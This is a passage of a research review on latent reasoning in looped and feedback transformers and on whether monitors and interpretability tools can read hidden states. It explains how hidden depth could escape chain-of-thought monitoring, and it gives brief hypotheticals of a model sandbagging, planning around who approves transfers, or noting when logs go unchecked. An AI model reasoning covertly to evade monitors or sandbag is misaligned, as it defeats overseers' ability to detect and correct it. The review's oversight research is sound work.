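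A fixed point shows when the model's hidden state stopped changing, but not whether the model reached it through a series of reasoning steps. A model that solved a problem in six dependent steps could also settle once it had the answer. To tell whether it reasoned this way, researchers have to find the intermediate results.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* looked for intermediate reasoning steps in Huginn. The researchers gave the model arithmetic problems and converted its hidden states into words partway through the computation. If the model worked in steps, the result of the first step should have appeared before the final answer. They found little sign of this, though they say their results do not rule it out. The model may hold its intermediate results in a form that this method cannot translate.

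The evidence from Ouro is more mixed. Zhu and colleagues asked the smaller Ouro model whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, and recorded its answer after each loop. The answers after the second loop matched those after the third in 551 of 1,000 cases, and those after the fourth in 361. Simple classifiers, or *probes*, that read the hidden state at the end of one loop could not reliably predict the answer after the next. The developers take this to mean that each loop contributes to the model's reasoning and can change its answer.

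The loops clearly changed the answers, but 36% agreement is strange for a yes-or-no question, since two coin tosses would agree about half the time. For agreement to fall below that, the later loop must have systematically reversed the earlier answers, for example by moving from mostly "yes" to mostly "no". Such a shift could come from a general bias towards one answer, without the model reconsidering individual pairs.

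Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, tested whether information placed in one loop lasts until the output. They inserted the pattern for a concept into Ouro's hidden state and asked the model to name the concept. It usually answered correctly only when they inserted the pattern in the final loop. A chain of inferences needs early results to survive into later loops, so this is some evidence against Ouro using its loops that way. But the inserted patterns were unrelated to the text, and a model that removes noise from its hidden state could discard them while keeping its own intermediate results.

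The best evidence for new inferences comes from small models trained only on the task being tested. Zhu's team trained tiny transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions and give only the answer. In this table, the expressions have up to 24 operations, and every model except the last passes each token through 12 layers.

| Design | Accuracy on the longest expressions |
|---|---|
| 12 distinct layers, run once | 34.8% |
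| 6 layers, looped twice | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, looped four times | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, looped six times | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run once | 11.0% |

Three layers looped four times did far better at evaluating nested expressions than twelve separate layers, with the same depth and the same amount of computation. Refining a guess would not be enough for this task, because the value of a nested expression depends on the values inside it. Looped models also needed fewer training examples to learn to combine three facts, but they stored no more facts than ordinary models of the same size, at about two bits per parameter for both. Zhu and colleagues suspect that looping makes procedures easier to learn, because a looped model has to learn a procedure only once, whereas an ordinary model has to learn a separate copy for each depth at which it might be needed.

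The conflicting findings make sense if training determines how a model uses its loops. Most words on the internet are easy to predict without a chain of inferences, so training mainly on web text favors using the loops for refinement, while training only on chained problems requires using them for chained inference. Reinforcement learning on hard problems might move a general-purpose model from refinement towards chained inference. Ouro's developers tried reinforcement learning and got no significant improvement, partly because the standard software for it assumes that every token passes through the same number of layers.

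### A fixed width and a growing problem

Running the layers more times lets a model do more computation before each token, but it doesn't add memory. A written chain of thought can grow with the problem. If a search turns up 500 possibilities, the model can write down all 500 and return to any of them. A looped transformer has to fit its intermediate results into a hidden state that stays the same size however many times it loops, and each loop overwrites the results of the previous one.

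At 16 bits per number, Huginn's hidden state could hold as much information as 5,280 tokens of text. The usable amount must be much lower, because the layers have to retrieve each item from among all the others, and small differences get lost in the arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues prove that a looped model can search a network of facts in few loops, but the model in their proof needs hidden states with two numbers for every point in the network, so width can become the constraint. A network of 50,000 points would need a width of 100,000, and Ouro's width is 2,048.

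The main reply to this objection is that attention in every loop can reach all the earlier tokens, so a looped model doesn't have to keep everything in one hidden state. Huginn seems to use this. On a set of hard science questions, its accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question. With one worked example added, it kept rising until about 20 loops, and with 25 to 50 examples, until 32. On another test, its score rose from 38% to 49% when the prompt supplied a relevant fact.

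This reply applies better to reading information than to storing it. While a model is choosing its next token, it can read the hidden states of earlier tokens but cannot change them, so it has to store any new intermediate result in the current token's state. Filler tokens would add more states to write to, so a model with both filler tokens and loops could store more results as well as run more serial steps. An AI agent with 100,000 tokens of logs and emails in its context could use its loops to connect a few facts, such as who approves transfers and when that person is away, without outputting any text. Comparing hundreds of possible plans would be much harder, because the agent would have to store its conclusions about each one.

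### How many steps looping has bought

No study has measured how many more dependent facts a large general-purpose model can combine with each added loop, so any figure is a rough estimate. If each serial step takes three layers, the second pass allows about seven more steps in Nanbeige4.2-3B and nine in Loopie. The larger Ouro model's three extra passes allow 48 more, but its scores barely improve after the third of its four passes, so it probably uses far fewer.

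Ordinary models with 60 layers also have room for about 20 steps, but manage only two to eight. If looped models use their layers about as well, doubling the depth would add two to eight steps per token. They might do somewhat better, since looping helps a model reuse what it has learned. The arithmetic experiment supports this, although its 24 operations took fewer than 24 serial steps, because a model can work out separate parts of an expression in parallel.

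Looping has therefore been shown to add a handful of useful steps per token, and perhaps a dozen or two if the model is trained to use them. That is enough to matter for schemes that need only a few hidden inferences, such as sandbagging on a slightly unfamiliar test, but far too few to replace the thousands of tokens that reasoning models write on hard problems. Huginn and Ouro both get their best maths scores when they write out their reasoning.

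This estimate assumes that each new token starts again from the first layer and can read earlier tokens' hidden states only from the same loop or an earlier one. A common way of saving memory breaks that assumption. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could keep only the last loop's attention records while generating text, with almost no loss of accuracy on school maths problems (about 78.9% either way). The first loop at each new token can then read what the fourth and last loop computed at the previous token, so a chain of hidden steps can continue from one token to the next.

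## Carrying hidden states from one token to the next

A chain of hidden steps that continues from one token to the next has no fixed limit on its length. Suppose a 60-layer model runs its stack four times for each token and starts afresh at the next one. No hidden path through it can be longer than 240 layers, however many tokens it writes. If the model instead runs its stack once per token but passes its top hidden state to the bottom of the stack at the next token, the path grows by 60 layers with every token. It exceeds 240 layers at the fifth token and reaches 300,000 layers after 5,000 tokens.

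A model with latent feedback need not write down any of its reasoning. Each filler dot it outputs adds another pass through its layers, whereas filler dots add almost no serial depth to an ordinary transformer. In principle, the model could work through a long plan while a monitor sees only dots.

### Extra depth from a shared cache

Looped models can acquire such a path when they share attention records between loops to save memory, as Ouro does. Huginn can do this with a fixed number of storage slots, which its loops reuse. *Recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* gives an example with ten loops and five slots. The sixth loop overwrites the first loop's record, so at the next token, the first loop reads what the sixth loop stored. The path grows by about five loops per token and is about 1,000 loops long after 200 tokens, although the model runs no more than ten loops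 for any one token.

To establish a limit on hidden depth, a developer therefore has to disclose which loops can read which records, as well as the loop count. There is no sign so far that a model has used this route for reasoning. Ouro shared its records only while generating text, not during training, so training did not reward using the route.

### Replacing written steps with hidden ones

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", creates the path on purpose. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, describe how a model answers a question this way:

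1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that opens the hidden reasoning.
2. The top layer produces a hidden state. An ordinary model would use it to pick a token, but Coconut feeds the whole state into the bottom layer as the next input.
3. The model repeats this a set number of times. Each state it feeds back is a "continuous thought".
4. A second marker closes the hidden reasoning, and the model writes its answer as ordinary text.

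The researchers used GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and gave it six latent thoughts for each school maths problem. That takes seven passes through the model, so the longest hidden path is 84 layers.

A model that has only received tokens as input can't use hidden states without practice, so the team introduced them in stages. The model first learns from solutions with every step written out. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first written step, and the model has to produce the remaining steps and the answer. Four thoughts then replace the first two steps, and so on until no written steps are left. Training scores only the remaining text, so the thoughts have to help the model predict that text but don't have to encode the words they replaced.

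This table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly. GSM8K is the set of school maths problems. In ProsQA, the model reads a description of a network of made-up categories ("every yumpus is a rempus") and has to work out what follows about one of them.

| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
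| Same stages, with filler tokens for thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Trained to answer at once | 16.5 | 76.7 |

Hao and colleagues present ProsQA as a case where hidden reasoning beats written reasoning. After one continuous thought, the model still spread its probability over several possible next categories, and after two it favoured a branch that had not been its first choice. They compare this to a search that keeps several paths open, whereas a written chain has to commit to one. But a model trained in the same stages without continuous thoughts did almost as well, so the staged training accounts for nearly all of the gain on ProsQA. The maths problems are better evidence that the hidden steps help, because continuous thoughts beat filler tokens there by 10 points, though they fell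 9 points short of written reasoning.

Two features of the method have kept its chains short. Coconut did no better than a model that answered immediately when its training didn't start from written solutions. Training with n thoughts also takes n + 1 passes, one after another, so 1,000 thoughts would take 1,001 passes for each example. An ordinary transformer can train on every token of a written solution at the same time.

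### Whether the hidden steps get used

CODI, a successor to Coconut, drops the training stages and trains one model in two modes. As the teacher, the model writes out its reasoning. As the student, it produces a fixed number of continuous thoughts and then answers. Training pushes the student's hidden state just before the answer to match the teacher's, so that the thoughts have the same effect as the written steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced both Coconut and CODI on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is still small.

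To test whether CODI's thoughts form a chain, Liang and Pan (2026, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*) trained a three-layer version on arithmetic problems with known intermediate results. Given the numbers 7, 3 and 4, the model has to multiply 7 by 3 and add 1 to get 22, then multiply 22 by 4 and add 1 to get 89. Results wrap around at 50, so the answer is 39. This is a two-hop problem, and 22 is the intermediate result.

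On two-hop problems, the researchers found the intermediate result in the hidden states during the six latent steps. The model also relied on it. When they stopped the answer position from attending to the hidden reasoning, accuracy fell to 3.8%. The model did the essential work in the first few steps. When the researchers gave it a wrong second number and copied in hidden states from a correct run, this repaired about 80% of the answers at the first latent step, up to about 70% at the second, and none at the later steps.

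On three-hop problems, both intermediate results appeared. On longer problems, which had four to 31 hops, only the last one or two did. Liang and Pan varied the number of latent steps from 1 to 20 on the 31-hop problems but did not find a longer chain of intermediate results.

The model could do this because the arithmetic discards information. When numbers wrap around at 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information from earlier steps is lost. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information. A model can therefore often work out the answer from the last few inputs. When the researchers made the numbers wrap around at 41, a prime, no step lost information. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the traces of intermediate results disappeared. A second task without modular arithmetic showed the same pattern.

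A missing intermediate result doesn't by itself prove that the model took a shortcut. Two rounds of multiplying and adding are equivalent to one round with different numbers, so the model could have merged neighbouring steps, as the clerks did in the locker puzzle. But merging works just as well with a prime, where the model failed, so it had evidently not learned to merge steps. The study covers only a tiny model on artificial problems, but it is a reason not to treat the number of latent steps as the number of inferences a model makes. A plan in which every early detail still matters at the end would be closer to the prime case, which CODI could not handle.

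### Falling behind written reasoning, and catching up

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that no earlier latent method matched written reasoning on maths above 1 billion parameters, and that the gap widened as models grew. Their design, LOTUS, nearly closes the gap. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Base model | Answer at once | CODI | LOTUS | Written reasoning |
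|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 19.1 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 52.7 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 60.8 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

LOTUS combines loops with filler. It places 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, and runs all the model's layers over them six times, with each loop receiving the previous loop's hidden states. During training, each block has to match one step of a written solution, with each position predicting one token of that step. Without this training target, accuracy at 3B parameters was 63.3%. The number of loops mattered more, with accuracy rising from 14.6% for a model trained with two loops to 52.6% with four and 70.0% with six. Adding a seventh loop after training did not improve accuracy.

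The six loops set LOTUS's hidden depth, and adding blank positions doesn't increase it. So LOTUS caught up with written reasoning without the unlimited depth that makes latent feedback worrying. It could do so because 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps. LOTUS therefore shows that a few loops and many parallel positions can replace a short written solution, but not that hidden states can replace thousands of tokens of reasoning.

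Developers may still want such designs because they are fast. When the written solutions used full sentences, LOTUS finished its reasoning 6.9 times as fast as the model that wrote its reasoning out, and scored about the same (68.1% against 68.4%).

### Keeping the text and adding a second channel

Coconut and LOTUS remove the written reasoning, which a developer or a regulator would at least notice. A model can also go on writing normally while it passes hidden states along beside the text. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, a study mostly from Microsoft, built a model of this kind with 1 billion parameters. An ordinary transformer discards its top hidden state after choosing a token. The full-bandwidth transformer sends that state, a list of 1,536 numbers, back to the bottom of the stack:

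input_t = (W^H h_{t−1}) ⊙ σ(W^G e_t)

Here h_{t−1} is the top hidden state from the previous position, and e_t is the list of numbers that represents the token just written. Training sets the matrices W^H and W^G. The function σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If an entry from the hidden state is 2.0 and the token's entry is 0.25, the next pass receives 0.5. The token therefore controls how much of each number from the hidden state gets through. The researchers chose this arrangement so that the model couldn't simply ignore the hidden state, though in a small test the model didn't ignore it with a plain sum either.

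Generating text this way adds less than 1% to the computation, since the model has already computed the hidden state. Training is harder. Each position now needs the finished state of the one before, so the model would have to go through a document one token at a time. Wang and colleagues approximate this with several passes over the whole text:

1. The first pass is an ordinary one, with no feedback.
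2. The second pass moves every top hidden state one position to the right, combines it with the token there, and runs the stack again at all positions at once.
3. The third pass does the same with the states from the second.

With k passes, a hidden state can influence inputs up to k − 1 tokens later. Extra passes require more computation, so the team used ordinary training for the first 75% of the run. When the rest used only two passes, the model worked at the length it had trained on but became unstable when feedback continued for longer. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed this. The model's error then stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback, and it was similarly stable in a later test with 1,000 rounds. The researchers found the schedule by experiment and can't fully explain why three passes are enough.

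The next table compares versions after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The feedback model trained on 400 billion tokens, but extra passes raised the compute used to what 600 billion would normally take. The HumanEval and MBPP coding scores count problems solved within three attempts.

| Test | Ordinary, 400B tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice | Ordinary, 1,000B tokens |
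|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

Turning feedback on improved the same trained model by about 1 to 4 points, with almost no extra compute per token. The gain is modest, but feedback adds little to the cost of serving a model to millions of people.

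Before instruction tuning, feedback also tended to shorten the model's written reasoning on maths problems, but the effect weakened afterwards. Wang and colleagues suspect that the example solutions, which ordinary models had written, taught the model to spell everything out again. If so, training the model on its own answers might keep the written reasoning short and leave more of the reasoning unwritten.

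### Why the total depth stays the same and the hidden depth rises

Wang and colleagues state that latent feedback adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text. Sheffield and colleagues consider the same design among the most concerning for oversight, because its opaque depth equals the depth of one pass times the number of tokens. Both statements are correct because they describe different paths.

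When the 24-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, the last token depends on about 24,000 layers of computation in sequence. This is true with or without feedback, because even an ordinary transformer cannot start on one token until it has chosen the one before. In an ordinary transformer, that path passes through a written token after every 24 layers. With feedback, the model still writes a token at every step, but the path can go through the hidden state instead, so all 24,000 layers can run in sequence without passing through a token. By Redwood's approximate formula, opaque depth rises from 1,776 to about 1.8 million.

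Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder, and suggest building monitors that read the hidden states directly.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that the trained model uses little of this depth. The researchers wanted to rebuild the model's attention records from stored text without replaying it token by token. They took four of its solutions to maths problems, averaging 420 tokens, and ran a few parallel passes over each. Three passes reproduced the records to within about 1.2% and gave the same top choice for the next token at 99.88% of positions, and further passes barely helped.

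Three passes contain only 72 layers, while the longest hidden path through 420 tokens has about 10,000. If the model had been building a chain of hundreds of hidden steps, each depending on the one before, 72 layers should not have been enough to reproduce its behaviour. So most of what the hidden states added must have come from the last few tokens, or from work the model could do in parallel.

That fits the way the model was trained. No batch had more than three passes, so training directly rewarded hidden states only for being useful one or two tokens later, not for starting a long chain. Stability may also work against long chains, since later passes add little to a state that settles within three. Reinforcement learning might change this because it rewards whole answers, which the model generates with feedback running from each token to the next. Wang and colleagues outline how such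 training could work but have not tried it.

### Feedback from every layer

Three months later, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the top layer is the best one to feed back. The top hidden state is used to choose the next token, which the next position receives anyway. In two models, they tried each block of layers as the source. The best source was the seventh of eight blocks in one model and the eighth of ten in the other.

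Their design, Attention Latent Feedback, avoids having to choose. Each block has two parts, one for attention and one that processes each token separately. Every part reads a weighted mixture of the previous token's outputs, from its own level up to the top, and blends it with its normal input. Leaving out a rescaling factor, the blend is

input = (1 − ρ) × current token + ρ × feedback

where ρ starts at 0.01 and training adjusts it separately for each part. The top state also goes back to the bottom of the stack, as in the full-bandwidth design. The model trains normally for three quarters of the run and then with two passes.

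The largest model had 4.0 billion parameters and used 162 million per token. Its average score on 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%, compared with 46.3% for full-bandwidth feedback. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters, ordinary training needed 1.38 times as much text to get the same result. Feedback added about 1% to the compute needed to generate a token and 25% to the compute needed for training. Xiong and colleagues note that a developer who can enlarge both the model and its training data could use that 25% to train a bigger ordinary model and do about as well. Feedback is therefore most attractive to developers who are running out of good text or who need to keep the model small enough to serve cheaply.

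Parts of the model mainly read from their own level and the three above it, and a version restricted to those four levels kept 89–94% of the gain. Links this short would still remove the limit on hidden depth, because a path that climbs four levels at each token and drops back at the next gets four levels longer with every token. It grows more slowly than a path through the whole stack.

These results provide even less evidence about long hidden chains than Wang's do. The 17 tests scored prewritten answers using three parallel passes, so the model never had to generate a solution. They show that it helps to have access to what the deeper layers computed for the last couple of tokens. Even so, interest in the idea is growing. Xiong and colleagues list nine other designs that send hidden states from one token to the next, including one from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

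### Invented tokens and hidden memories

A model can also reason in tokens that mean nothing to a reader. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) adds new symbols to a model's vocabulary and teaches it to reason in them. At first the model sees a written solution, then a string of the symbols, then the answer. The symbols can draw on the written solution but the answer can't, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the symbols. Next, the model practises producing the symbols from the question alone. Reinforcement learning then rewards strings that lead to good answers. In one example, 13 symbols replace eight lines of algebra about a car journey. Across tests of maths, following instructions and combining facts, the method used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens and performed about as well as written reasoning.

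Sheffield and colleagues count every such symbol as opaque, so the hidden depth grows with the length of the string, as it does in Coconut. But the channel is much narrower than Coconut's, because a symbol from a set of 64 carries at most 6 bits. A developer can also log all the symbols and look for patterns in how the model uses them, whereas continuous thoughts have no such set of symbols to start from.

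Hidden depth can also build up outside the text, as in the models with opaque memory that Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider. The same would be true of AI agents that exchanged hidden states instead of messages, and of some models that adjust their own weights during a task (test-time training), because the new weights can carry results that never appeared as text. Sheffield and colleagues worry most about versions of test-time training in which the original training shapes those adjustments to be useful later. They consider opaque memory somewhat less concerning than Coconut because it feeds states back less often. But opaque memory could carry a half-finished plan from one conversation into another, and a monitor reading the second conversation would find no record of how the plan began.

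## Whether the hidden steps can be read

A developer can save every hidden state, so a plan that a model never writes down stays hidden only if nobody can interpret those states. Researchers mainly use three methods to interpret them.

### Three ways of turning a hidden state into words

The cheapest is *vocabulary projection*, also called the logit lens. A language model ends with a table of numbers, W, that turns the top layer's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A researcher takes a hidden state h from earlier in the computation, rescales it, and applies the same table:

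scores = norm(h) × W

The reading is the list of tokens with the highest scores. If "Italy" ranks high while a model processes a question about a boot-shaped country, the model has probably worked out which country the question means.

The table often returns nonsense for states from the middle of the stack because it was meant only for states from the top. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) therefore convert an early state into the form of a later one before using the table. They measure how small changes in the early state affect the later one, average the result over 1,000 passages of text, and use that average to do the conversion.

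The second method is to train a probe, which requires choosing in advance what to look for and supplying examples with and without it.

A *natural language autoencoder* describes a hidden state in whole sentences. One model writes the description, a second tries to rebuild the state from it, and training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. Researchers don't have to choose in advance what to look for. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions could reveal knowledge a model had not stated, show that a hint had misled it, and detect when it silently made something up. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but further training could make some of them worse. The descriptions also contain false claims, which the researchers were able to reduce.

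### Reading Huginn between loops

The decoding in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* used short sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. Huginn gets only 19% of such questions right when it has to answer at once. The researchers kept 67 that it answered correctly and that had only single-digit results. The intermediate result and the answer both rose in the rankings within the first few loops, with the answer ahead. At around the sixth loop the two usually swapped places, which might mean that the model was checking its answer against the intermediate result.

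The choice of lens also made a large difference. For the last of Huginn's four repeated layers, plain projection gave words like "unity" and "friendships", but passing the same state through the model's exit layers first gave digits. For the first repeated layer, plain projection gave digits and the exit layers gave words like "clarification". A monitor using the wrong lens would have seen unrelated words in the middle of a calculation.

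Competing answers are easier to read from the hidden state than intermediate steps are. In *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, from a 30-hour BlueDot Impact research sprint, von Busch (2026) asked Huginn for 732 + 359 and decoded the state after each of 32 loops. For the third digit of the answer, the top token was 0 until loop 22, then changed to the correct digit, 9. With only 16 loops, the model would have written 1001 or a similar wrong answer.

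*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) used the same kind of readout on 260 four-choice questions. Huginn first spread probability across the options, then concentrated it on one. In 32% of cases, the model later switched to another option. The option it dropped was usually the wrong one closest in meaning to the question. These switches improved accuracy by 34%.

The readout through the exit layers gives the token Huginn would output if it stopped at a given loop, so it shows which answer is most likely at that point but shows little about why.

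Wang and Reid's lens did recover some of the intermediate steps. They gave Ouro the text "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The lens showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the first loop, and "Italy", which was not in the prompt, in the second. When Huginn was given a similar question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second loop onwards. The lens also helped explain why Huginn wrongly answered the euro when asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Huginn's hidden states contained almost no trace of Italy.

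Wang and Reid also found that the lens could fail without warning. Their first version translated every state into the form of Ouro's final state and decoded the first three loops as punctuation, although "Italy" was present from the second loop. In Huginn, a lens worked only for states within about two loops of its target.

### What a probe's success or failure proves

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether probes could identify a digit given in a maths question. Ten copies of each question differed only in that digit, so any difference between their hidden states at the end of the prompt had to come from it. In the smaller Ouro model, a probe that compared the copies identified the digit 92–97% of the time. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was right 15–23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Training on thousands more questions raised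 this to 36%. The highest accuracy for an ordinary probe on any of the four models tested was 52%, after training on about 45,000 questions.

Like the ordinary probe, a monitor has only the prompt that the user sent, so it could miss information that is demonstrably in the hidden state.

A successful probe can also mislead. Irrelevant numbers and colour words left traces in the same place, so a probe that appears to find a computed result may be picking up the inputs to the computation. A probe can also find information that the model is not using at that point. When Qwen, an ordinary transformer, answered a two-hop question, a probe could identify the unwritten intermediate country at the last token with 92–100% accuracy. Yet replacing the entire hidden state there did not change the answer, because the model had used the country earlier.

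Probes may also add less information than they seem to. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that probes could predict, before a looped model answered, whether its answer would be correct. But on 1,164 harder questions, the model's confidence in its next token, combined with simple facts about the question, predicted correctness about as well.

### Looking for a known solution

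Coconut replaces written reasoning steps with continuous thoughts, so researchers can check whether those thoughts still encode the steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) did this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* for versions of Coconut and CODI built on GPT-2. They first checked whether the models needed their six thoughts. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models usually gave the same answer without them, so only the thoughts from the maths problems were worth decoding.

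In one problem, a woman solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The steps are 3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The researchers projected each of Coconut's thoughts onto the vocabulary and kept the top ten tokens. The top token was "30" for the second thought and "40" for the fifth. A program then worked backwards from the answer, checking whether the numbers needed for each step appeared at an earlier position or in the question. The table shows how often it found a complete correct solution.

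| Problems | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 93% | 71% |
| Answered correctly, two steps | 99% | 85% |
| Answered correctly, five steps | 38% | 20% |
| Answered wrongly | 36% | 24% |

As a check, the researchers also had the program search for solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length. It found at least one for only 7% of Coconut's correct answers and 2% of CODI's, so keeping ten tokens per thought does not by itself explain the high rates.

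The fall at five steps is based on only 13 problems for Coconut and 20 for CODI, but it suggests that longer plans may be harder to read. Either the projection misses some of the steps, or the models reach the answer without taking all of them, as Liang and Pan found with CODI. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give examples of missed steps. In one, Coconut represented 30% as "30", while the program searched for 30 divided by 100. They therefore regard their figures as a lower limit on what a reader could recover.

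A greater difficulty is that the program must be given the solution before it starts. When the model went wrong, it usually followed some other line of reasoning, which the method cannot identify.

### Forcing the reasoning through readable tokens

Unlike the models described so far, DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a hidden vector that blends the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at 608,016 if these vectors count as unreadable, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If the vectors count as readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary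 model.

To find out which figure is fairer, the researchers rebuilt each vector the model passed on from only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, and made the rest uninformative. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests.

This is stronger evidence than a readout from Huginn or Coconut, because those models can still use whatever the readout leaves out. Here the researchers removed what they could not read, and the model still worked without it. However, the remaining tokens keep their exact probabilities, which could carry information that a list of tokens doesn't show.

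The surviving tokens were also mostly easy to understand. With the 3% cutoff, over 85% of them matched the final token at the same or a nearby position, or were similar to it in meaning. With the top-eight rule, many late tokens did neither. By then the model usually gave one token a high probability and the other seven looked like noise, but the researchers could not rule out that some carried hidden reasoning.

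The final text did leave out a necessary step in one case. The task was to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, writing "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes put in the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and only then replaced it. The 3 was plainly visible in the intermediate tokens but not in the finished text.

Monitors that read only the written reasoning and answers did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with ordinary Gemma. However, most of those responses spanned many blocks, which the model writes one after another in the usual way. Reasoning within a single block might be harder to monitor.

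### Whether a variable loop count helps the reader

Looping might help with oversight. Huginn was trained with varying loop counts, so its exit layers had to turn states from every depth into a sensible next token. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that each loop ends at the same place in the network, so its output can be read without approximation. An ordinary transformer's middle layers have no such built-in exit. If a 15-layer stack runs four times, a developer gets three readable intermediate states that an ordinary 60-layer model lacks, and could log them for the monitor.

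Wang and Reid's measurements give some support to the idea that training makes hidden states readable, mainly at the points where it scores the model's output. When they applied plain projection to Huginn's states, the top token matched the one the model went on to write at 15–25% of positions, whatever the depth. In the middle layers of an ordinary Qwen model, the match rate was never above 9%. Ouro's training scores the output of every loop, and its match rate was 64–71% at the ends of loops but only 1–7% inside them.

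But it makes only the next token readable. If a looped model writes 5,000 tokens with four loops each, the log contains 20,000 one-token guesses, most of them for common words like "the". If the model works out while writing that nobody checks the logs on Thursdays, that conclusion need not appear in any of the guesses. "Italy" became readable inside Ouro's loops only with a specially fitted lens.

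In six of the eight looped models that Olszowiec and colleagues examined, the top token was already final after the first loop for 76–89% of the tokens the models wrote. In Huginn, the figure was only 33%. But 73–88% of the total change in those six models' predictions came after the first loop, and a log of top tokens would not show this change. A monitor could concentrate on the tokens where the top token does change, but the log would not show why it changed.

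The model can also carry information that the readout doesn't pick up. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) trained small looped models to predict the next token after every loop. The readout rescaled each hidden state to a standard size before scoring it, so the state's original size didn't affect the score but still carried over into the next loop. In the smaller model, that size grew to about 39,000, compared with about 44 when the readout did not rescale. A single overall size could not hold a plan, and resetting it barely affected the predictions. But the experiment shows that training every loop to produce a good output controls only what the output depends on, which leaves plenty of room for other information in a hidden state of several thousand numbers.

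A looped model may therefore be somewhat easier to read than an ordinary model of equal depth. But this helps little if the loops add depth, because a few one-token guesses are a poor substitute for the sentences the model would otherwise have had to write.

### Whether such methods could replace readable text

Redwood Research thinks the DiffusionGemma work is worthwhile but doubts that such methods can fully replace the chain of thought, and predicts that they will become less effective as models grow.

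It illustrates the problem for natural language autoencoders with a hypothetical model that repeatedly turns its final hidden state into a long block of text, rebuilds the state from the text, and continues from there. Every step passes through words, but if the text is detailed enough to rebuild the state almost perfectly, the system does the same thing as one that passes the state along directly. Because training favors text that helps rebuild the state, the words may become an arbitrary code and lose their ordinary meaning. If this happened, one would expect long training to hurt some audits, as Bazzani and Mossing found it can, though their finding could have other causes.

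Interpretability researchers have reason to be more confident. The tools that worked on DiffusionGemma and Coconut are among the simplest available, and Engels and colleagues hope that natural language autoencoders will work where those fail. Some readings have also passed a causal test. Wang and Reid edited the hidden-state directions that their lens associated with particular words, and the models' answers changed as expected.

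The two sides disagree more about future models than about today's. Engels and colleagues warn that their results depend on DiffusionGemma's design, which pulls the hidden vectors towards ordinary tokens, and that a lot of reinforcement learning could make the vectors much harder to understand. Redwood's prediction about size is still mostly untested, because Huginn and the versions of Coconut and CODI that Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded are far smaller than a frontier model.

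### Known answers and concealed intentions

Nearly all of these decoding results come from tasks with known answers. The researchers knew that 2 × 3 is 6, that Tokyo is the capital of Japan and which of four options was right, so they knew which token to look for. None of the experiments on recurrent models gave the model a hidden goal and then recovered it from the hidden states. The closest are Bazzani and Mossing's audits for silent fabrication and misleading hints, which concern things a model has not admitted.

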